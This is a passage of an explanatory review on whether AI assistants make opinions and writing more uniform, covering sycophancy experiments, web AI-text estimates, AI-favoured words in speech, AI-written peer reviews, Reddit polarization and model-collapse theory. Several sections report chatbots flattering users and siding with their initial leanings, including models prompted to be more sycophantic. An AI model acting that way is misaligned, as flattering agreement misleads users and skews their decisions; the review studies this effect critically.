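Some experiments show that sycophantic answers can affect people. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) summarizes an experiment in which Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared a model prompted to be sycophantic with one prompted to avoid sycophancy. People who used the sycophantic model were less willing to repair a past conflict with someone. If both people in a conflict used such a model, each might be less willing to make peace. Rathje and colleagues found that standard models did not affect people's attitudes on four highly polarized political issues, but models explicitly instructed to flatter or challenge users sometimes did. In both studies, the clearest effects came from prompts that made the model unusually sycophantic or unusually critical.

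### When a sycophantic chatbot reduces differences

Conlon and Schwardmann tested whether ordinary sycophancy is enough to push people apart. In March 2026, 1,510 people in the United States each completed 10 of 30 decision tasks, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger, forecasting a company's earnings or rating a policy that raises incomes but causes inflation. Participants said which of two directions they leaned, then either decided straight away or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbot's instructions were meant to imitate a product like ChatGPT, and the opening message, which participants could edit, told it which way they leaned.

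The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's initial leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in every task. But it still narrowed the gap between the average choices of people who leaned up and people who leaned down. The gap was about 1.03 standard deviations without the chatbot and 0.22 smaller with it, a reduction of about a fifth.

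One side moved down by 0.11 standard deviations and the other moved up by 0.10. Where the two sides are about equally large, a study that reported only the average choice would have shown almost no effect.

In another condition, the chatbot had instructions to help people feel confident about their leaning. The share of supporting considerations rose to 77%, and the narrowing almost disappeared (0.03 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero). Sycophancy therefore works against convergence, but a typical amount was not enough to cancel the effect of the information in the answers. People may have overlooked the arguments against their own leaning, so even a few could have influenced them a lot.

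These results surprised researchers. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

Some of the convergence was an improvement. In tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, and people who make fewer mistakes differ less. But the convergence did not differ significantly in tasks that depended on personal preferences or moral judgements, which have no correct answer.

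Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that a smaller gap between two sides doesn't guarantee a smaller overall spread. Suppose two people who lean up both choose 5, and two who lean down both choose 3. If a chatbot leads the first pair to choose 2 and 7, and the second pair to choose 1 and 6, the gap between the averages halves, but the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 2.5. Real changes are unlikely to be so extreme, but the experiment supports a claim about opposing sides more directly than one about overall variety.

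It also casts doubt on sycophancy as the explanation for *DeliberationBench*'s results. Conlon and Schwardmann's chatbot usually learned at the start which way a person leaned, which made flattery easy, yet people with opposite leanings converged. The subject matter more likely explains the contrast. Few people have a settled view on how to play an economic game they have just read about, while many have held opinions about taxes or voting for years and connect them with their party. The two studies also measured different gaps, one between people with different initial leanings and the other between parties.

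Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. The researchers sent the standard opening messages to 54 other models and found that the ordinary version of their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and that sycophancy had not clearly risen over time. Developers who train on users' ratings may therefore have little reason to increase sycophancy much further. But participants spent only three minutes on an unfamiliar task, which is a poor test of what people enjoy over months of conversations about their own lives.

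### The claim that chatbots moderate opinion

Some commentators expect assistants to moderate opinions in general. John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* suggests this in "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (28 March 2026). In the passages that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes, he compares chatbots to radio and television, which gave a few elite voices a large audience, and uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans' political opinions.

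According to the news site Hvylya, his analysis suggests that Grok nudges people towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudge them towards the centre-left. A chatbot that moves most people slightly to the left would still pull someone on the far left towards the centre. MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* attributes the moderation partly to training text from sources such as Wikipedia. If that is right, preference tuning isn't needed to explain the moderation, since base models learn from the same text.

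But the analysis did not measure changes in anyone's opinion. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that the users were language models, half of which were instructed to hold particular opinions based on the survey. Burn-Murdoch estimated a user's opinion after a conversation by averaging the user's initial position, weighted 80%, and the chatbot's response, weighted 20%. Rosen-Birch objects that the UK persuasion experiments Burn-Murdoch cites used models instructed to persuade, and do not show that people generally move a fifth of the way toward a chatbot's position.

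The weights also guarantee convergence unless the chatbot's responses differ from user to user. If every user moves a fifth of the way towards the same position, the standard deviation must fall by 20%.

A small extension of the earlier calculation shows how much they would have to differ. Suppose an assistant has a default position $m$ but gives up a fraction $s$ of its disagreement with each user. Someone with opinion $x$ then hears the position $m + s(x - m)$. If they move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards what they hear, the standard deviation of opinions is multiplied by

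$$1 - \lambda(1 - s)$$

The table uses Burn-Murdoch's assumption that $\lambda = 0.2$.

| What the assistant does | s | Standard deviation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Argues equally strongly for the opposite side | −1 | 60% |
| Takes the same position with everyone | 0 | 80% |
| Meets each user halfway | 0.5 | 90% |
| Agrees exactly with each user | 1 | 100% |
| Takes a more extreme version of the user's view | 1.5 | 110% |

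A sycophantic assistant can therefore still moderate opinion, as long as it doesn't agree completely with the user. This may reconcile Burn-Murdoch's analysis with *AI Pandering*. Hvylya reports that Burn-Murdoch's results held after he allowed for sycophancy, which suggests that $s$ was below 1. The audit found that chatbots often moved towards the user, which suggests that $s$ was above 0.

William Brady and Eli Finkel, who study polarization at Northwestern University, expect $s$ to rise. In *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, they argue that advertising will reward developers for keeping users engaged, and that people seldom return to a product that challenges them. They point out that social media companies did not set out to polarize anyone either. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, though it says the ads do not influence the answers. Brady and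 Finkel's forecast is based on incentives, and Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of models found no clear upward trend so far.

Brady and Finkel also note that the most encouraging results, such as chatbots reducing belief in conspiracy theories, come from chatbots designed to challenge people with evidence. *Just the Facts* (2026) finds that such conversations work even for people who don't much trust AI. Belief fell by 10.7 points among those whose trust was one standard deviation below average. When only believers change their minds, they move closer to everyone else, so opinions do become more alike. But these results show little about how chatbots affect opinions when nobody has asked them to argue.

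### What favours convergence

People's opinions are most likely to converge when an assistant gives everyone similar information on a question they have no firm opinion about. Convergence is less likely when the assistant adapts to each user's views, or when those views are too settled to change.

Disagreement from the assistant can also help. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports that 59% of people changed their opinion after talking to a chatbot that always opposed them, compared with 31% for a balanced chatbot and 33% for one that reinforced their view. The study had only 83 participants, and the difference between the opposing and reinforcing chatbots was not statistically significant. If people moved towards the arguments they heard, a chatbot that opposes everyone would bring the two sides closer together.

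An assistant can affect convergence indirectly by changing how people talk to one another. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), when people prepared for a group discussion with an AI guide, the gap between the group's most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion. It shrank by 0.45 and 0.37 points in the two comparison conditions. Most of the narrowing evidently came from talking to other people, since it also happened without the guide.

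Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied whether AI-suggested messages affect who talks to whom. In their experiment, 711 people discussed a divisive topic in small online groups and could switch groups between rounds. When an assistant based its suggestions only on the user's own stance, people remained as sorted by opinion as before. When it also took the other members' views into account, the groups became more mixed. Simply telling people to communicate this way had no detectable effect. Opinions could later converge in mixed groups, but people could also continue to disagree more amicably.

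None of these experiments compared a preference-tuned model with its own untuned version. Prompts can make a model more sycophantic or more persuasive, but they don't show which of the two preference tuning does more. Tuning that mainly teaches a model to agree raises $s$ and weakens homogenization, while tuning that mainly makes answers more convincing raises $\lambda$ and strengthens homogenization wherever the model doesn't fully agree with its users. Researchers could test which effect is larger by randomly assigning people to discuss the same proposals with Olmo 3 from either before or after DPO, and comparing the spread of opinions in the two groups.

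## Observation of published text and online debate

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, published stories, news articles and research abstracts have come to vary less in complexity, and words that AI assistants favour have spread through writing and speech. But comments on Reddit's largest political forum moved further apart politically in the months after the release. Unlike the experiments, observational studies can follow how people write over several years when they use assistants as they please. However, researchers did not randomly assign people to use assistants, so each change has several possible causes.

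### How much of the web AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI in August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 10% of English-language pages in July. Both teams sampled Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used the same detector, Open Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues left out pages with very little text and corrected for the detector's errors, including the AI text it misses, while the Pew figure is the share of pages that the detector flagged. Language doesn't explain the gap, because AI text is more common on English pages than on others. The correction is imperfect, since it still puts AI text at 0.8% to 4.9% of pages in 2019, depending on the kind of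 site, when the true share must have been close to zero.

Both figures include pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Among the minority of pages dated after its release, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in 35%. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found that by mid-2025 the share was about the same among newly published websites.

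Readers probably see less of this text than a count of pages suggests. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, such as small-business sites, but on only 11.6% of pages from the most connected sites, which include Wikimedia and the Internet Archive.

Dolezal and colleagues also tested whether the web had become more uniform. For each month from August 2022 to May 2025, they took the longest paragraph from each page in a sample and calculated the average similarity between pairs of pages. Pages were more alike in meaning in months with more AI text (a correlation of 0.47, $p = 0.004$). The correlation for writing style was 0.24, which could be due to chance. Yet 83% of the US adults they surveyed leaned towards agreeing that individual styles were giving way to a uniform voice.

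The style result doesn't show that the public is wrong. With about 33 monthly samples, the true correlation for style could plausibly be anything from −0.1 to 0.5, a range that includes the correlation for meaning. The result for meaning is also open to doubt, because AI text increased throughout the period and would correlate with anything else that changed steadily, such as the balance between commercial and personal sites.

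AI pages were 33% more similar to one another than other pages were (0.0701 compared with 0.0526). The effect on the web as a whole depends on how closely AI pages resemble human ones. If 35% of pages come from AI, about 12% of random pairs are two AI pages, 42% are two human pages and 46% are mixed. If mixed pairs are as similar as human pairs, average similarity rises by only 4%. If the similarity of mixed pairs is below about 0.048, the average falls, because the difference between AI and human pages outweighs the similarity among AI pages.

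### Complexity in stories, news and abstracts

Sourati and colleagues showed in experiments that models usually narrow the range of styles when they rewrite texts, and they looked for the same effect in published writing. They calculated the variance of their complexity score for each month from January 2018 in three collections. The first contains 318,490 stories from a Reddit forum where people respond to writing prompts. The second contains 379,583 articles from the US local news site Patch. The third contains the abstracts of 80,238 papers on computational linguistics and computer vision from arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication. The Patch series ends in November 2023 and the other two end in November 2024.

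For each collection, the researchers fitted a straight line to the variance before ChatGPT's release, then allowed for a sudden change at the release and a different slope afterwards. They also ran a Granger test to check whether earlier variance and the share of AI text in earlier months together predict the variance better than earlier variance alone.

| Collection | Trend in variance before release | Sudden change at release | Trend afterwards | Did AI use predict variance? |
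|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Falling | Yes ($p = 0.002$) |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Drop | Falling | No ($p = 0.114$) |
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Falling faster | Yes ($p = 0.036$) |

All three slopes turned downward or became steeper. This is the best evidence so far that the narrowing seen in experiments also occurs in published text, although each series has its own weakness.

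The variance of arXiv abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT existed, and it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. The trend may well have changed, but a decline that was gradually speeding up for other reasons would look much the same when compared with a straight line. Both research fields also grew quickly in these years, and newcomers may write differently from established researchers.

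Local news is the only collection with a sudden drop at ChatGPT's release. This makes AI a less likely explanation for the drop, because people took months to adopt ChatGPT and its effect should have built up gradually. A change in who wrote for Patch, or in how the site handled articles, could produce a sudden drop. The later decline in the news series was only just significant ($p = 0.049$) and covers a single year.

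The Granger tests are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest. For Reddit, the test used the previous 20 months of both series, which meant estimating 41 numbers from 62 months of data. ChatGPT didn't exist for most of those months, so the "share of AI text" measured in them was mainly the detector's false alarms. Sourati and colleagues suggest that Reddit's lag was longer than arXiv's (20 months versus five) because adoption was slower, but a model that estimates so many numbers from so few months can't support that explanation. The test for local news found no link, but it had even less data, so its result is equally inconclusive.

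The detector, Binoculars, further complicates the result because it flags text that a language model can easily predict, and some of the complexity features also depend on predictability. The researchers reply that they relate the share of flagged texts to the *variance* of complexity, not its level. But the average of each feature rose over the same period, and some features, such as the share of a text's words that are distinct, have a ceiling. As with the opinion scale in the first section, scores that move towards a ceiling can bunch together, which reduces their variance.

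Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) announced that language models "are making writing styles more similar", citing more than 880,000 texts. But the sample for measuring change over time is 71 or 83 monthly figures per collection. The 21% to 50% fall in variance that the release reports comes from the rewriting experiment, so it doesn't measure how much published writing has changed.

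### AI-associated words in writing

Individual words are easier to track than complexity. Bestvater and colleagues counted features typical of AI writing on pages published after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Commas before the last item of a list | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
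| AI-typical words, such as "delve" and "pivotal" | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

The AI-typical words became more than twice as common, but most of the increase came between the first and second halves of 2023. The figure for the first half may be unreliable, since few pages in those early samples can have been dated after November 2022. From the second half of 2023 to 2026, the words became only 21% more common, although the share of .com pages with signs of AI more than tripled. Newer models may use these words less, or writers may now delete them.

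News writing in other languages shows a similar but smaller change. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences per language and compared its endings with the real ones. He then took the 20 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that the model overused most in each language and counted them in actual news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages, and the average change was +15.1%. Words that the model used about as often as people did became 4.5% less common on average.

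If rises and falls were equally likely in each language, a split as uneven as 26 to 8 would occur about 0.3% of the time. This split is more informative than the tests for single languages, which found a significant change in all 34. With billions of words, even a small change in which newspapers the collection includes will produce a significant result, and Juzek had no information about sources to correct for this. The changes ranged from an 89% rise in Romanian to a 33% fall in Persian, so the mix of sources probably matters a good deal.

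The words the model overused also had similar meanings across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 languages. But Juzek cautions that this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more alike. The overused words also depend on the model. The ranking of English words overused by GPT correlated at 0.85 with Claude Haiku's but at only 0.46 with Gemini's.

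### The same words in speech

Unscripted speech shows whether people have picked up an assistant's words themselves better than writing does, because writers can paste those words in.

*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared word use before and after 2022 in 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts. On a weighted average, 20 AI-associated words became about 23% more common, while their synonyms hardly changed. Five of the words rose significantly, including "align" and "boast", but "crucial" and "realm" fell significantly. "Delve" rose by 47%, but speakers used it so rarely that the increase could be chance.

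Changes in the podcasts could explain part of the average. The researchers took equal numbers of episodes from before and after, but Lex Fridman's episodes became much longer, and his share of all words rose from about 21% to 31%. "Align" is also a technical term in AI, which technology podcasts surely discussed more after ChatGPT appeared.

A much larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), avoids some of these problems. It now covers podcasts up to April 2026 and analyses 824,634 conversational episodes that a classifier judged unscripted. For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release. Thirteen to 18 months after the release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" about 44% more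 than this comparison predicted. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates well before the real one, they found no such change.

Use of "delve" then fell. By early 2026, it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. Yakura and colleagues suggest that speakers began to avoid the word once it became notorious as a sign of AI, and that newer models also use it less. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and stayed above their earlier levels.

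To test whether chatbots can cause such changes directly, the same researchers had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. It was told to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

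This shows that people can adopt an assistant's words in their own speech, at least for a few minutes. They do so with human partners to a similar degree, but millions of people talk to the same few assistant models. The experimenters chose which synonym the chatbot used, so the effect doesn't depend on preference tuning, though tuning may influence which words people pick up from ordinary assistants.

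### Why shared new words can increase variety

If everyone starts using the same new word, it seems obvious that their language has become more alike. But that is true only if the new word pushes out enough of the alternatives. Suppose writers choose "explore" 70% of the time, "examine" 25% and "delve" 5%. The chance that two writers choose the same word is

$$0.70^2 + 0.25^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.555$$

If "delve" rises from 5% to 20% entirely by replacing "explore", the chance of a match falls to 0.405. Word choice becomes more varied because "explore" is less dominant. If "delve" instead rises to 80%, leaving 15% for "explore" and 5% for "examine", the chance of a match is 0.665, and word choice becomes less varied.

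Most of the words in these studies are still rare, so their spread resembles the first case more than the second. Yakura and colleagues also found that the words ChatGPT avoids did not become less common in podcasts. People seem to have added words without noticeably giving up others. To show that vocabulary has narrowed, a study would have to measure the whole range of words speakers use, not only a list of AI favourites.

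### Peer reviews and research topics

Scientific peer review depends on experts judging the same paper independently, so it could be particularly harmful for reviewers to use the same AI assistant. Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. A detector classified 21% of the 75,000 reviews as AI-generated, although the conference prohibited such reviews.

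The researchers selected about 9,000 papers that each had one review written entirely by a person and one written entirely by AI, so the AI reviewers cannot have received better papers. They had GPT-4o label the strengths and weaknesses each review mentioned. The AI reviews paid less attention to a paper's clarity, relevance and impact, and more to whether others could reproduce the work, scale it up or put it to practical use. They also scored papers a point higher on average.

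Reviewers of the same paper may still differ in ways that affect their scores. A reviewer who has an AI assistant write the review may be less interested in the paper, or more lenient, than one who works alone, so the difference in scores could come partly from the reviewers themselves.

Scores can rise without becoming more uniform. If 21% of reviews are a point higher and nothing else changes, the variance of scores increases by about 0.17. The difference in criteria is more relevant to homogenization, since reviewers who use assistants may all check for the same things and overlook the same faults. If each paper has four reviews and each review has a 21% chance of being AI-generated, about 20% of papers get at least two such reviews, and so have fewer independent opinions than their editors think.

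AI may also affect which subjects scientists study. According to a summary by Abdulhai and colleagues, Hao and colleagues (2024) found that AI use raises individual researchers' output and citations three- to fivefold, while the range of topics that scientists study collectively shrinks. Doshi and Hauser saw a similar conflict between individual benefit and collective variety in AI-assisted stories.

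The study by Hao and colleagues provides little evidence about preference tuning, however, because it covered AI tools in general, including machine learning methods much older than chatbots, most of which were never preference-tuned. These tools work best where data are plentiful, which alone could draw researchers towards the same subjects. The comparison between individuals also has a selection problem, because ambitious and well-funded researchers may adopt new tools first.

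### Political comments on Reddit

The clearest observation pointing away from homogenization comes from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people. The study compared the three months before and after ChatGPT's release, then subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns.

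They scored each comment's politics from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by how often it used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants". After the release, comments by liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.003 to the left and those by conservative-leaning commenters moved about 0.003 to the right. Scores are so close to zero that this shift was enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. Comments also became slightly less toxic and hostile in both groups.

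Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy. In their data, replies that looked AI-assisted shifted from their author's usual position towards that of the post they answered. This moderates a liberal's reply to a conservative but reinforces the shared view in a reply to another liberal, and the reinforcing effect was larger. The shift was about four times as large among less active authors, whose comments had become longer and more predictable, as one would expect if they were using ChatGPT.

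The explanation depends on a poor method of identifying AI-assisted comments. The researchers labeled as AI-assisted the 30% of comments that a detector from 2019 rated least likely to be human. Three of the four periods came before ChatGPT, yet the detector gave the average comment in the whole sample only a 28.6% probability of being human, so it was evidently reacting to something other than AI.

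Counting phrases can also make people seem to agree when they are only discussing the same topic. A reply that disputes a post about "gun violence" may well repeat the phrase, which makes it look more liberal whatever its position. Longer comments are more likely to include such phrases, so an increase in length alone might make some authors look more partisan.

The effect is also surprisingly large so soon after ChatGPT's release. Suppose people used ChatGPT for 2% of comments in its first three months. If the other comments stayed the same, that 2% would have to be 0.15 further from the centre than the comments they replaced to shift the overall average by 0.003. One comment that Wang and colleagues reproduce, which openly quotes ChatGPT, scores only 0.053.

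Some other event might therefore be responsible. The US midterm elections took place three weeks before the release, and the comparison relies on a single earlier winter. The researchers repeated the analysis with false release dates three weeks, six months and a year earlier and found no polarization, which makes the elections a less likely cause. Those tests can't rule out events that came after the release, such as the long fight over electing a House speaker in January 2023.

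### Similar style, different opinions

Reddit stories became more uniform in complexity while political comments on the same site moved apart. These results are compatible because they come from different forums and periods and are based on different measures. An assistant can give everyone a similar tone while helping each side state its own case. Röttger and colleagues found this combination in an experiment, where AI help made writers' opinions seem more extreme and their apparent confidence more uniform.

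Polarization can be a form of local homogenization. If replies echo the posts they answer, comments within each thread become more alike while the threads grow further apart. Suppose opinions have a variance of 1 within threads and 1 between them. If echoing lowers the variance within threads to 0.6 and raises the variance between them to 1.5, the total rises from 2 to 2.1. The forum as a whole then looks slightly more diverse, although someone who reads a single thread sees less disagreement.

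Wang and colleagues stress that their data concern what people post and not what they believe.

### What observation can separate

Published text can change because AI wrote some of it, because people imitate AI, or because different people are writing. Researchers can partly separate these causes. Unscripted speech contains little AI-written text, so the podcast studies are better evidence of imitation than word counts from web pages. In written collections, researchers could remove the texts that a detector flags and check whether the rest still became more alike. This test would be rough, because detectors are less reliable on text that a person and an assistant wrote together.

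Following the same authors over time helps test the third possibility. If people with unusual styles stop posting stories, the variance falls even though nobody has changed how they write. Wang and colleagues compared authors with themselves, so their result doesn't depend on newcomers. Sourati and colleagues tracked the variance of each whole collection, but they could repeat the analysis using only people who posted both before and after ChatGPT's release.

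None of these methods isolates preference tuning. ChatGPT's release gave the public both a tuned model and a free, simple way to use it, so a change after that date could come from either. Nearly everyone who has used an assistant since then has used a tuned one, which leaves no large group of base-model users for comparison.

Vocabulary could provide an indirect test. Juzek and colleagues found that base models already overuse "suggest" about as much as assistants do, whereas "crucial" is overused only after post-training. If words like "crucial" spread through human speech and words like "suggest" did not, post-training would be the likely source. The test wouldn't distinguish preference tuning from supervised fine-tuning, and it would need many words to be convincing. In the podcasts that Anderson, Galpin and Juzek studied, "crucial" became 25% less common.

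## Models of feedback into future training data

Text and opinions influenced by AI assistants can become training data for later assistants, so a small loss of variety could grow with each generation. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematical models and simulations. The results depend heavily on how much data untouched by AI keeps being added, and on whether people keep their own preferences.

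AI writing can feed back into future training data by three routes. In the text loop, AI writing on the web becomes training text for later base models. In the taste loop, people who are used to AI writing come to prefer it, and their judgements then guide preference tuning. In the judge loop, AI models replace human raters, as a GPT model did for some of Olmo 3's preference pairs.

AI text that could enter future training data is spreading quickly on the web. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of web pages with AI text has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before. About four-fifths of the growth since 2021 came from the least connected sites, so developers who favour well-connected sites when choosing training data would collect less AI text.

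### Authors and assistants that adapt to each other

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who adapt to an assistant while the assistant may adapt to them. Author $i$ has a current style $p_i$, such as how often they use a phrase, and a preferred style $r_i$ that never changes. If $q^t$ is the assistant's style at step $t$, the author's next style is

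$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\left[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q^t\right]$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is how fast the author changes, and $\lambda_i$ is the weight they give to the assistant's style rather than their own preference. The developer then retrains the assistant on what the authors wrote:

$$q^{t+1} = \kappa\, q^t + (1-\kappa) \sum_j w_j\, p_j^{t+1}$$

where $\kappa$ is how much of the old style survives and $w_j$ is author $j$'s share of the training text. (Thejaswi and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\kappa$, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.)

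The analysis compares three cases. In the first, all authors share an assistant that never changes, so $\kappa = 1$. In the second, they share an assistant that is retrained, which follows the second equation with $\kappa$ below 1. In the third, each author has a personalized assistant. A fraction $\rho$ of its new training text comes from that author, and the rest comes from everyone.

Suppose one author would prefer to use a phrase in 20% of their texts and another in 80%, and each gives half weight to the assistant. The table shows how often each ends up using the phrase.

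| Assistant | First author | Second author | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Fixed at 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Retrained on both authors equally | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Personalized, $\rho = 0.5$ | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Personalized, $\rho = 1$ | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The retrained assistant may also start at 0.9. If the authors adapt fully at each step and none of the old style survives retraining, they first move to 0.55 and 0.85. Retraining on their average moves the assistant to 0.70 and the authors to 0.45 and 0.75, which average 0.60. With repeated retraining, the assistant approaches 0.50, the average of the authors' own preferences. The gap between the authors is 0.30 after each step, so retraining moves the shared norm without narrowing their differences any further.

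This happens because both authors respond to the same $q$, which cancels when one style is subtracted from the other. If everyone has the same $\lambda$, the final gap between any two authors is

$$p_i^* - p_j^* = (1-\lambda)(r_i - r_j)$$

whether or not the developer retrains the shared assistant. The gap would be the same even if preference tuning pushed the assistant's style to an extreme after every round.

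The result changes if authors give the assistant different weights. Suppose the first author gives it a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2. A fixed assistant then leaves a gap of 0.06 if its style is 0.9 and 0.54 if its style is 0.1. A retrained assistant leaves a gap of 0.19 whatever its initial style, so retraining can widen or narrow the gap. In Thejaswi and colleagues' main simulation, which had 100 authors with varying weights, retraining narrowed the differences.

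The model's most important assumption is that each writer's preferred style never changes. If writers came to prefer whatever style they had ended up with, and the process then started again, the gap in the example would halve each time, from 0.60 to 0.30, 0.15 and so on. The outcome therefore depends more on whether people's tastes recover between uses of an assistant or drift along with it than on whether developers retrain on their text. Thejaswi and colleagues did not estimate any of the weights from real writers, and their model covers style, not ideas.

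They also ask why people would give an assistant so much weight. In their model, writing like the assistant makes a text easier to read but less true to its writer. It also makes everyone else's writing less distinctive, and writers ignore this harm to others. Suppose the benefit of conforming has a strength of 3, and the penalty for abandoning one's own style and the value of standing out each have a strength of 1. Each writer then chooses $\lambda = 2/3$, although $\lambda = 1/2$ would be best for the group. At $\lambda = 1/2$, diversity, measured by squared distances, would be 2.25 times as high.

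### Model collapse

Thejaswi and colleagues assume that retraining copies writers' average style perfectly. Real models learn from a limited sample of text, which adds a second way to lose variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can happen when each model trains on its predecessor's output.

When models train on the output of earlier models, rare content disappears first. Suppose a model uses a phrase in one sentence out of 1,000, and the next model trains only on 1,000 of its sentences. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. In that case the next model cannot learn it, and neither can successors trained only on that model's output. In the simplest version, where each model copies the frequencies of a fixed set of options, this process always ends with a single option. Shumailov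 and colleagues call the loss of rare content early model collapse. In late model collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has little variety.

They tested this by repeatedly fine-tuning a small language model, OPT-125m, first on Wikipedia text and then on text generated by the previous version. Later versions became worse at predicting real text, but only slightly worse if 10% of the original text stayed in the training data. Later versions also produced more text that was highly probable under the first version, along with some errors the first version would never have made. The researchers generated the text with beam search, which searches for highly probable continuations, so rare content probably disappeared faster than it would have with random sampling.

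Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such studies discard old data, while developers usually add to it. They trained small language models on simple children's stories and had each model write as many stories as the original dataset contained, to train the next. The models' errors on the original kind of story grew with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

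Their analysis of a simpler statistical model shows why. If new data replace old data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first round. If data accumulate, round $i$ adds only $1/i^2$ as much, because the new data are a shrinking part of the total. The sum can never exceed

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

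Some variety can be lost even when the error stays bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on accumulating pictures of faces, the generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. This kind of loss matters most for rare styles and minority views. The "real" stories in their language experiment came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment started with text from tuned assistants, not people.

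### Where the collapse debate stands in 2026

Researchers disagree partly because they define model collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues said the model had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues conclude that standard practice can avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse, but that the loss of rare content is a real threat.

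Some results still sound alarming. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further as its training set grows, though this doesn't mean that the model gets worse with each generation. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes that a single sequence of models may lose all its diversity even when the average error over many sequences looks acceptable. This matters because developers can't afford to train many sequences and average them.

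The newest theory is more reassuring. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study a developer who keeps all old data and adds new batches without knowing which items are real. The model learns the mean and variance of a bell curve, and it eventually learns both correctly if

$$\sum_t (\text{real share of batch } t) \times (\text{batch } t\text{'s share of all data so far}) = \infty$$

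With batches of equal size, the second factor shrinks roughly like $1/t$. The sum of $1/t$ grows without bound, so any fixed share of real data, however small, is enough. Even without new real data, the damage is limited. For example, if the first batch has 1,000 real items, the expected variance never falls more than 0.2% below the true value.

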